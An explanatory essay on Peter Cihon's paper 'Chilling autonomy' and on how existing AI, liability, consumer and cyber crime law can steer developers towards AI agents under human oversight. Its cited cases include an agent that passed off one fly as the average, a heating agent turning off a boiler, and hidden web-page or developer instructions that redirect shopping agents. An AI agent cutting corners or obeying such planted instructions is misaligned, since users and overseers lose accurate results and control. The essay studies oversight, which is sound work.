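# Peter Cihon's "Chilling autonomy": using existing law to keep AI agents under human oversight

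## What does "Chilling autonomy" argue?

*Chilling autonomy* is a short 2024 paper by Peter Cihon on governing AI agents. These are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning and taking actions, such as browsing, running code or buying, with limited supervision. Cihon argues that governments can start with existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cyber crime, which offer "tools to steer AI development towards agents that enable appropriate human oversight". Human oversight here means a person's practical ability to see what an agent is doing and to approve, correct or stop it.

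"Chilling autonomy" was a poster at the second Generative AI and Law workshop (GenLaw '24), part of the machine learning conference ICML, in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Cihon, its only author, worked at the time for the code-hosting company GitHub, where he led AI and cybersecurity policy before he entered public service, according to TechCongress' biography *Peter Cihon*. The workshop's organisers planned a programme on intellectual property, misinformation and privacy. Their page, *2nd Workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw ’24)* by Lee, Cooper and colleagues (2024), lists about sixty posters and six more papers with spotlight talks, and Cihon's is the only title that mentions AI agents. GenLaw "is not an archival venue", as Grimmelmann (2024) noted in *GenLaw 2024*, his live record of the day, so the paper is closer to work in progress than to a finished publication. This account of Cihon's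 argument rests on the paper's two-sentence abstract.

### An agent that shops

By April 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released agents that type, click and scroll in a web browser. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives ordering groceries, reserving restaurant tables and booking flights as typical tasks. If a user asks such an agent for running shoes in a given size, under $120, by Friday, it searches several shops, compares reviews, picks a pair and pays. A chatbot would answer with a list of shoes. According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), the difference is that an agent turns the user's high-level goal into a plan and acts on it across websites, files and tools.

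*Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), acknowledges that people in the field have not settled on a definition of "agent". The wording from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires only "a degree of autonomy", as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). Cihon's argument is about the degree of autonomy.

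In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a follow-up to the workshop paper, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) use a narrower term, *decision autonomy*, for an AI system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. A shopping agent that pays and then sends a receipt has much more of it than one that fills the basket and waits for the user to press "pay". Decision autonomy is distinct from skill, since the same language model could run both agents and both could be equally good at finding shoes. It is also distinct from the stakes, so Cihon and colleagues score an agent's potential impact (which actions it can take, and in what environment) and the oversight over it separately. An agent with the user's main credit card can do far more damage than one with a $50 gift card, even if both ask permission equally often.

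*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) divides oversight into design decisions made before a system runs, operational decisions made while it runs, and review afterwards, when people can no longer change what the system did. For the shoes, a spending limit is set before the purchase, a confirmation screen appears during it, and a receipt comes afterwards, which is of some use if the shop takes returns.

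Cihon's phrase "appropriate human oversight" leaves room for agents to take some actions without a person's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It also recommends monitoring, reviewing actions in batches and using other AI systems to help with oversight. Under this approach, a shopping agent might reorder shampoo without asking but stop for approval before buying a non-refundable flight.

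### From shared commitments to enforcement

Cihon's argument starts from agreement that he takes to exist already, since he wants oversight "in line with shared global values and commitments". The abstract does not name these, but three international texts are obvious candidates: UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of AI, the OECD's AI principles and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. According to a Partnership on AI essay on the law and policy site Just Security, all three apply to agents as well as to other AI, and all emphasise transparency, safety, security and respect for human rights. These values are broad, and a government could hold all of them without minding whether a person or an agent approves a payment. UNESCO's text comes closer to Cihon's aim because it includes a principle on human oversight and determination. None of the three is binding, though, so an argument that rests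 on them needs some other source of pressure on developers.

It needs that pressure because developers build agents to work without people. Cihon and colleagues say so directly in the 2025 paper, and they cite *Chilling autonomy* when they add that the risks of autonomous systems have drawn the attention of policymakers around the world. For some evidence of how developers set agents up, they examined AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Every AutoGen agent has a setting for human input with three values. On "always", the agent seeks input after each step; on "terminate", it continues until it receives a command to stop; and on "never", it does not wait for a person once it has started. Three researchers read the source code of ten applications built on AutoGen and scored seven of them at the "never" end. Two always consulted the user and one fell in between.

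Ten applications is a small sample, and the scoring is rough. An agent set to "always" can still proceed after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply, and an application that consults its user may be running sub-agents that consult nobody. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after each mouse click. The study does establish that developers can require human approval with a line of configuration. It also found that application developers mostly kept the framework's defaults. If that pattern holds, a change by the few people who write frameworks could spread to many products, and there would be few technical obstacles to making that change for legal reasons.

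The legal reason is supposed to come from four bodies of law named in Cihon's abstract. Some statutes address AI itself, such as the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which sets stricter duties for uses it classes as high-risk. Liability law settles who pays when a product or a careless act injures someone. Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive treatment of buyers. Cyber crime law covers unauthorised access to computers, in the United States mainly through the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The two statutes mentioned here are only examples of what falls within these fields.

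A sceptic would attack this step. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, holds that existing legal frameworks do not account for autonomous agents. Consumer statutes assume a human buyer who reads the disclosures and makes an informed choice, but in the case of the shoes no human read anything. Tort law, which deals with liability for wrongful harm, relies on a link between somebody's intent and the damage, and an agent may do things that no programmer anticipated. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie agree that the law is unsettled but expect courts and regulators to look, in general, to the people and firms behind an agent. The two positions are partly compatible, because a statute can fit agents badly and still give a claimant enough to sue the company that built one. The prospect of that suit may be enough for Cihon's purpose.

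The rest depends on enforcement by regulators, prosecutors or private claimants. The paper's subtitle is "Policy enforcement for human oversight of AI agents". AI-FAR, a Cambridge research programme, says in its profile *Peter Cihon* that the project evaluates existing legal mechanisms for keeping meaningful human control over AI systems, as part of a wider agenda of enforcing policies that reduce AI's risks.

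In the abstract, Cihon proposes to "steer" development towards AI agents that people can oversee. Despite the title, he does not call there for a general slowdown or for new statutes. By contrast, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, another poster presented in Vienna, Trout (2024) proposed a special liability regime for the developers of the most advanced models, with mandatory insurance, on the pattern of nuclear power.

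### How a chilling effect works

A chilling effect occurs when the prospect of legal consequences discourages conduct before anyone brings a case. Lawyers mostly use the phrase as a criticism, for instance of a vague law that frightens people out of lawful speech. Cihon uses the same effect against AI agents that act without human oversight. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls ordinary tort liability a "stick" because it compensates victims and also deters harm in advance. Deterrence is the relevant function here.

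An example with invented numbers, which is not from Cihon, shows what the deterrence depends on. A shopping agent makes 100,000 purchases. Without user confirmation, it makes 200 harmful errors, such as buying a wrong item that the shop won't take back, and each error costs someone $500. If the agent asks the user to confirm every purchase, errors fall to 50, but each confirmation costs $0.40 in lost sales and running costs.

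Confirmation therefore costs $40,000 and prevents 150 errors, which would have caused $75,000 of harm. It is worth having overall, but the developer decides whether to use it and counts only the harm it will have to pay for.

| Share of harm the developer pays | Developer's saving from confirmation | Cost of confirmation | Net result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7,500 | $40,000 | −$32,500 |
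| about 53% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| 80% | $60,000 | $40,000 | +$20,000 |

The break-even share is the cost of oversight divided by the harm it prevents, here 40,000 ÷ 75,000, or about 53%. A developer who considers only money will include confirmation above that share, even without a court order, and leave it out below.

The share in the table is an expected value, so enforcement can matter as much as the text of a statute. Suppose the law already makes the developer liable for every harmful error, but only one victim in ten recovers the money. The developer's effective share is then 10%. If regulators and claimants raise the recovery rate to eight in ten, the share rises to 80% and the developer changes the design, even though the law is the same. A legislature could also change the share by changing who is liable. The European think tank interface proposes leaving liability largely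 with the user when an agent has little autonomy, and shifting it towards developers as the user's control shrinks.

The result depends on who bears the cost of confirming. Much of the $0.40 might be the user's time, which the developer can ignore unless annoyed customers leave. If the developer bears only half the cost, break-even drops to about 27%.

It is even more sensitive to whether confirmation works. The example assumes that users catch three errors in four. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants went through a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which overreached. In the initial sample, the group assigned to keep a human in the loop approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions shown to them in permission prompts, or 40.3%. If shoppers approved errors at that rate, about 81 of the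 200 would get through, confirmation would prevent roughly $60,000 of harm, and the break-even share would rise to 67%. Participants in another group first wrote four rules for the agent, and they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts. At that rate, confirmation would prevent about $33,000 of harm at a cost of $40,000, and even a developer who paid for all the harm would be right to leave it out. The second figure should be read with care because that group saw only the prompts its rules had not already settled, and the experiment did not simulate a shopping trip. Still, liability that leads developers to add confirmation achieves very little if users approve the prompts without reading them.

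Developers can also do better than a prompt on every purchase by asking only about the riskiest ones, which takes much less legal pressure to bring about. Suppose the riskiest fifth of purchases accounts for 120 of the 150 errors that confirmation would prevent. Asking only about those purchases costs $8,000 and prevents $60,000 of harm, so it pays for itself once the developer bears a little over 13% of that harm.

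Legal pressure can also be too strong. Suppose the agent earns its developer $1 per purchase after other costs, or $100,000 in all. With full confirmation in place, 50 errors remain and do $25,000 of harm. A developer who pays for that harm, plus $40,000 for the confirmations, keeps $35,000 and stays in business, as it should, because the agent does more good than harm. If penalties were three times the harm, the developer would pay $75,000 plus the $40,000, which is more than the agent earns, and would withdraw it. In this example, penalties above 2.4 times the harm would remove a useful product that people were already overseeing.

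Another speaker at Cihon's workshop, Daniel Wilf-Townsend, raised this danger in a talk on model deletion, a remedy by which a court or agency makes a company stop using a model trained on unlawfully used data. Forcing OpenAI to delete GPT-4 over the misuse of one blog post would be far out of proportion to the injury and could, according to Grimmelmann's notes on the talk, "create massive chilling effects". Wilf-Townsend wanted courts to consider whether the remedy is proportionate and how much the company is to blame.

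Uncertainty can act like an oversized penalty, because a developer who cannot tell what the law forbids has to plan for the worst case. Commentators at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) make a similar complaint about the CFAA, which they consider a blunt instrument for disputes over agents that browse and buy. A developer worried about the CFAA might add a confirmation screen, but it might just as easily stop its agent from visiting other companies' shops, which would not improve the user's oversight of the remaining purchases.

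## Can AI regulation require human oversight that works?

AI laws can require human oversight directly, whereas liability law mostly makes it expensive to go without. The leading example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it covers an agent only if the agent's use counts as high-risk.

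### What Article 14 requires

The article mainly binds the developer, whom the Act calls the provider. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
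- stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, known as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state.

Suppose a company uses an agent to sort job applications. The recruiter in charge must be able to notice that the agent has started rejecting everyone with a career break, reinstate those applicants and halt the agent. But Article 14 doesn't require the agent to get the recruiter's approval before rejecting someone. It requires prior human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two competent people must verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For all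 other uses, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves developers considerable choice about how much the agent can decide on its own.

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission considers the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover them. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is intended for use as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, toys and vehicles, or for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as employment decisions, credit scoring or insurance pricing. A system with a listed purpose can still be exempt from this classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence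 the decision.

The same agent can move in and out of the high-risk class as its use changes. AAIF, an industry foundation, gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents, which may be subject to few requirements under the Act. If a company connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, it may become high-risk. Buying shoes is not a listed high-risk purpose, so a shopping agent could spend a user's money without confirmation and never come under Article 14. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification, so a developer cannot avoid the high-risk class by involving a person.

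An agent that will attempt whatever a user types is harder to classify. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the draft guidelines would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the developer consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials suggest that such uses are feasible. If the Commission keeps that rule, developers of general-purpose agents will have to either comply with Article 14 or stop promoting their agents for hiring and credit decisions. Many cases will still be unclear. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a 2023 expert study that could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses, although the study predates the Act's final text.

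Lawmakers have also postponed the whole high-risk regime through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The wording of Article 14 did not change. A developer designing a hiring agent in late 2026 may well still be selling it in 2028, so the article can influence designs before it binds anyone. But it puts less pressure on developers than a duty already in force would, especially now that lawmakers have shown they are willing to move the date.

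### Where the Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Their main complaint about Article 14 is that it assumes a person can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. Agents can work faster than anyone can read and can hand tasks to sub-agents, and some of their actions are permanent. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there isn't one after an agent has emailed a rejection letter.

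Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that a kill-switch works only if somebody can specify in advance which events should trigger it. This is a good objection to automatic shut-offs, but it is less convincing against Article 14, which requires a stop button that a person can press for any reason. The difficulty with such a button is that the person may not notice the problem in time.

A second gap concerns deployers. On Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, the developer must design for oversight and tell the deployer which measures to take, but the deployer does not have to take them. The deployer must still assign competent, trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, and suspend it when certain risks arise. A developer could write detailed oversight measures into the instructions, which deployers have a general duty to follow. It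 is unclear whether that duty extends to complex oversight arrangements, which is strange because the deployer is closest to what the agent does.

Developers may lack information too. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model needs to know how that model fails, but the Act's disclosure rules for model makers are not detailed enough to support hands-on oversight. The companies that supply an agent's tools may fall outside the Act's main categories. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control among the risks that makers of the most capable models must assess, but it contains little about how to keep an agent under control.

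Enforcement also has problems. Developers classify most systems and assess their compliance themselves, and they don't need a regulator's approval before putting a system on the market. National market surveillance authorities generally police high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office polices general-purpose models and any system whose developer also made the underlying model. A national authority could therefore oversee the start-up's hiring agent while the AI Office oversees the model inside it. Developers must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to their system, which is difficult if a model, a tool and a deployment setting combined to cause the harm. A rejected applicant can complain to an authority but has no right to sue under the Act, though other EU law may allow it.

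The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, across six units including "AI for Societal Good". The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 200 people working on the Act's implementation. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute, and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. The authorities can impose fines, order recalls and, under certain conditions, read source code. But they will not catch many developers who break the rules if they cannot hire people who understand agents.

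### Reading autonomy from source code

A regulator that obtained the source code would still need a way to measure autonomy, because Article 14 ties oversight to a system's level of autonomy but provides no scale. Cihon and colleagues proposed one in their study of AutoGen. They examined orchestration code, the software that connects a language model to its tools, to other agents and to the user. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, also want regulators to concentrate on this layer. Inspecting code is cheaper than running an agent and carries no risk that the agent will do damage during the test, but it misses behaviour that appears only in use.

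Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications on five attributes, each with three levels. Actions and environment measure impact, while orchestration, human involvement and observability measure oversight. The table shows how many applications were at each level and how well the raters agreed.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only: 0 | Preset tools: 2 | Arbitrary code: 8 | 0.30 |
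| Environment | Restricted internet, memory and computing power: 1 | Isolated from the host machine: 2 | Access to internet and host machine: 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence: 2 | Flexible but finite: 5 | No set end: 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user: 2 | Consults on when to stop: 1 | Never consults the user: 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations: 5 | Logs: 5 | No logs: 0 | 0.47 |

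The raters scored applications by looking at particular settings in the code. For orchestration, they looked for a cap on the number of rounds of interaction. A cap above one put an application at the middle level, and no cap put it at the higher level. Five of the applications were the AutoGen-dependent projects with the most stars on GitHub, and the researchers picked the other five because they considered them significant in their own right.

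The separate scores are more useful than a single total would be. GPT-Academic always consults its user, but it can also run arbitrary code on the host machine with no set end to the interaction. Letta and Langflow are at the higher level on four attributes and the lower level on observability, so a user has a fair chance of seeing what they do but little control over it. An inspector applying Article 14 would want to know whether overseers can monitor each application and whether they can intervene, since the article requires both.

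Fleiss' kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance. If *P* is the share of pairs of raters who agree, and *Pₑ* is the share expected by chance given how often the raters use each level, then κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three raters reached 0.64 overall, or 64% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". Agreement on environment, observability and actions fell below that standard.

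The kappa of 0.30 for actions may exaggerate how often the raters disagreed, because eight of the ten applications ended up at the same level and raters would often agree by chance. If the individual ratings were distributed like the final scores, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that pairs of raters agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for orchestration, with its kappa of 0.67, gives about 80%, so the raters may have disagreed almost equally often on both attributes. The low kappa still shows that the scores for actions distinguish poorly between applications. One reason, according to Cihon and colleagues, is that developers can add their own tools or other frameworks, which do not appear in the AutoGen settings.

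Sub-agents make the human-in-the-loop scores less certain too. In Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, one sub-agent requires a person, as a fallback or as the main source of input, but the sub-agents that carry out the work do not. Yet Dream Team is one of the seven applications scored as never consulting the user, and GraphRag_Ollama is one of the two scored as always doing so. The write-up is also inconsistent about observability, since the text reports no applications at the lower level but the results table lists five.

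All ten applications were open-source projects built on one framework and aimed largely at developers, who tend to want logs. Commercial agents might score quite differently. The inspection also did not cover the underlying model, the goals that users set or what happens when an agent fails in deployment. The pilot study shows that an inspector can find out with fairly little effort whether an agent's code makes it stop and ask a person, but not whether the person's answer is any good.

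### When the person in charge cannot oversee

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. Users must do their own work while judging plans, tool calls and messages that arrive faster than they can read them. They get used to approving prompts and stop looking closely. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so their skill fades, and they are least prepared when a rare failure requires them to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation.

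Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as evidence of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely.

Their position paper reports no new experiment, and some of the evidence it collects is more directly relevant to the claim than the rest. Some of it concerns agents directly. Experienced programmers overseeing coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code which passes its tests is correct. The evidence on brain connectivity, by contrast, comes from people writing essays with a language model. The claim that overseers stop paying attention is well supported, including by the experiment in which participants approved 40% of overreaching actions. It is plausible but less well established that overseeing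 agents causes a lasting loss of ability.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people could never learn to do it.

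Samir Passi, one of the three, also carried out fieldwork with Ranjit Singh for Data & Society, so the two works are not independent, but the fieldwork adds direct observation. Passi and Singh followed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its answers fell within the permitted margin of error. When the team checked its method, they found that the agent had used a single fly, which happened to be close to the average, as a stand-in for all the others.

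The lead researcher described another error that is just as easy to miss. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting will attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code will still run without errors and produce a plausible graph.

A person assigned to approve the result would have approved the fly analysis. The scientists caught the mistake because they knew the correct method and had time to reconstruct the agent's steps. Most overseers will know less and have less time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

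Giving the agent more detailed instructions beforehand does not fully solve the problem. The biologists found that sparse instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while detailed ones cost more to run and risked giving away the solution. The fieldwork shows what oversight required in a case where it worked, but it covers one laboratory and a handful of episodes, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

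Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer can intervene usefully only if they know the system, can see what it is doing and have control over it. Developers tend to concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of an agent's work. The user then risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had no real chance of preventing. The text of Article 14 is better, since it mentions understanding, monitoring and automation bias as well as the stop button. But a deployer could still meet much of it with a training course and a dashboard, even if nobody reads the dashboard.

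### Fewer decisions, better placed

Requiring human decisions only at chosen points, as the Singapore Consensus recommends, is a partial answer. The Consensus draws on a Singaporean government framework with four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. Under such a scheme, the hiring agent could schedule interviews unattended but would have to hold its rejections for the recruiter to review in batches. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend similar measures, including batch review and firm limits on what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic's measurements of its agents in use, which the Consensus cites, suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which is some evidence that experience does not simply make people passive.

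Checkpoints of this kind would not have caught the fly error. Averaging speeds is neither risky nor irreversible, and nothing about the result looked unusual. Catching mistakes like that requires someone qualified to audit a sample of the agent's completed work, including the steps it took.

The Consensus also favours relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, which is sensible if approval prompts have to be rationed. But Mitchell and colleagues, as well as Passi and Singh, warn that reliable agents make people complacent. An overseer who rarely has to decide anything also gets little practice at deciding.

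Using one of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals, a deployer could at least measure the problem by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. If the company slipped 50 plainly wrong rejections into the recruiter's queue over a year and the recruiter reinstated only 15 of those applicants, it would be hard to argue that the oversight was effective. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks: the test is a form of workplace surveillance, employers could misuse the results in performance reviews, and a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what it should. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test. Without one, a regulator could confirm from the source code that the approval queue exists, but would have to take the company's word that the recruiter reviews what is in it.

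## How do liability, consumer protection and cyber crime law apply to agents?

The other three kinds of law in Cihon's abstract mostly apply after an agent has caused harm. Product liability and consumer protection law give developers the clearest reasons to build in human oversight. Criminal law gives them the weakest reasons, because a prosecutor usually has to prove that somebody knew what the agent was doing.

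### Liability when nobody predicted the harm

To win damages from a developer for negligence, a person must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused harm of a kind the law compensates. American judges often decide what care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented, as in the shopping-agent example. Leaving out a cheap approval step is therefore good evidence of carelessness.

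Suppose the owner of a block of flats tells the agent that runs the heating to cut the bills. One night in January it turns off the boiler, the pipes freeze and burst, and water ruins a tenant's furniture. The developer will say that nobody could have predicted this, which is a serious defence because negligence law does not hold people responsible for harm that a reasonable person could not have foreseen.

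*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that courts would misallocate responsibility if they accepted this defence just because the path to the harm was novel, complex or obscure. US courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. The developer may not have imagined the frozen pipes, but people who build agents know that agents sometimes pursue a goal in ways their users would never approve. The developer may therefore have been careless in letting this agent control a boiler without having to ask anyone.

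A California law in force since January 2026 rules out a cruder version of the defence. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that it "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They can still dispute foreseeability and causation, so the tenant's lawyer would still have to do most of the same work.

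Negligence law is much less useful against a shopping agent. A user who ends up with the wrong shoes has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, and negligence law in the United States and England usually does not compensate purely financial loss. The user might have a contract claim, but the developer wrote the contract and may have used it to limit its own liability.

### Does tort law need reform?

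Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law needs only targeted changes. He accuses many scholars of "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. They say, for example, that nobody can prove what caused an unpredictable system's mistake. He replies that courts already face this problem in medical malpractice, where a patient might have got worse even with proper treatment.

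Cihon does see some difficulties. One is that complex and opaque systems make proof harder. Another is that an agent may benefit people who never pay its developer, for instance by finding security flaws in free software. A developer who pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may withdraw an agent that is useful overall.

Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would matter in the United States, where makers are liable for manufacturing defects even if they were careful. For a design defect, the injured person usually has to show that a safer design was feasible. Herbosch's proposal would help victims and push developers towards better data, but it would do little for oversight. The ordinary design-defect rule is more promising for Cihon's purpose. The study of AutoGen applications found that developers can require human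 approval by changing one setting, which makes it hard to claim that no safer design was available.

The European Union has already made some of the changes that reformers want. Member states must put its revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. The directive expressly covers software. The tenant would have to prove that the heating agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses or has broken mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, the developer of a high-risk agent without proper oversight measures could therefore face a lawsuit as well as a fine.

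However, the directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it does not help the shopper either. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. It also does not apply to free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over agents still depend on each country's rules.

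### Moving liability to the developer as autonomy rises

The think tank interface proposes dividing liability between user and developer, which would be a bigger change. The proposal is modelled on the UK's law on automated vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator instead. The person becomes responsible again once the car has asked them to take over and given them enough time to do so. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

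In shopping, for example, the user would bear the loss from a mistaken purchase they had confirmed, and the developer would bear it if the agent had paid on its own. This would give developers a direct reason to ask for confirmation. But a developer could also avoid most of its liability by sending a stream of prompts that nobody reads, which would make the user the "moral crumple zone" that Passi and Singh describe.

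The UK scheme is better protected against this trick because a regulator decides whether a car can drive itself, and the company cannot hand control back without warning. Nobody authorises shopping agents this way, so a court would have to decide how autonomous an agent was, and even three researchers reading the same source code did not always agree about that. The proposal could still work if the user were liable only when the developer could prove that the user had a real opportunity to notice the mistake.

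### Consumer protection and the missing reader

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices without waiting for a victim to sue. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended harm.

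The deception rule applies most easily to developers' promises. If a company advertises that its agent "always checks with you before paying" and the agent doesn't, the FTC has a conventional case. A developer that never promised oversight hasn't broken a promise by leaving it out. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational agents to small businesses as a replacement for human representatives, over allegedly false claims about earnings and refunds. That case concerned the sales pitch more than the agents' autonomy.

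The unfairness rule could go further. An agent that spends a lot of money without a confirmation screen is easier to call unfair, because the screen gives users a chance to avoid an unwanted purchase. Companies that use these screens would reply that any user who pressed "confirm" could have avoided the injury. The experiment on permission prompts would be useful evidence against that argument, at least where the prompts were frequent or hard to read.

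Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, also objects that consumer law assumes a human reader. He warns that hidden instructions on a web page could trick an agent into buying something its user did not want. He is writing about EU law, but American disclosure rules have the same weakness.

The objection is strong for shops and buyers but weaker for developers and users, because a person still chooses the agent, usually after reading something about it. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that uses instructions hidden from users to make a shopping agent favour retailers who share their revenue. If the developer has told users that the agent looks for the best deal, this is a traditional case of misleading consumers.

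The same example also shows a gap in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" because they influence an agent that is supposed to work for someone else. She argues that they fall outside the existing categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing duties such as loyalty on them. Consumer law can deal with some of this behaviour in the meantime, but only if a regulator finds the hidden instructions.

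FTC enforcement is also a fairly weak financial deterrent. The agency usually cannot obtain civil penalties for a first breach of the general ban, although it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would address oversight more directly. It would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions and to have user authorisation that is documented, limited in scope and revocable.

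### Who accesses the computer?

The CFAA applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. It allows criminal charges and private lawsuits. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a private claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

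Amazon tried to use the act against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

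In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access after Amazon's cease-and-desist letter. The users' permission did not help Perplexity, because Amazon had refused to give its own permission.

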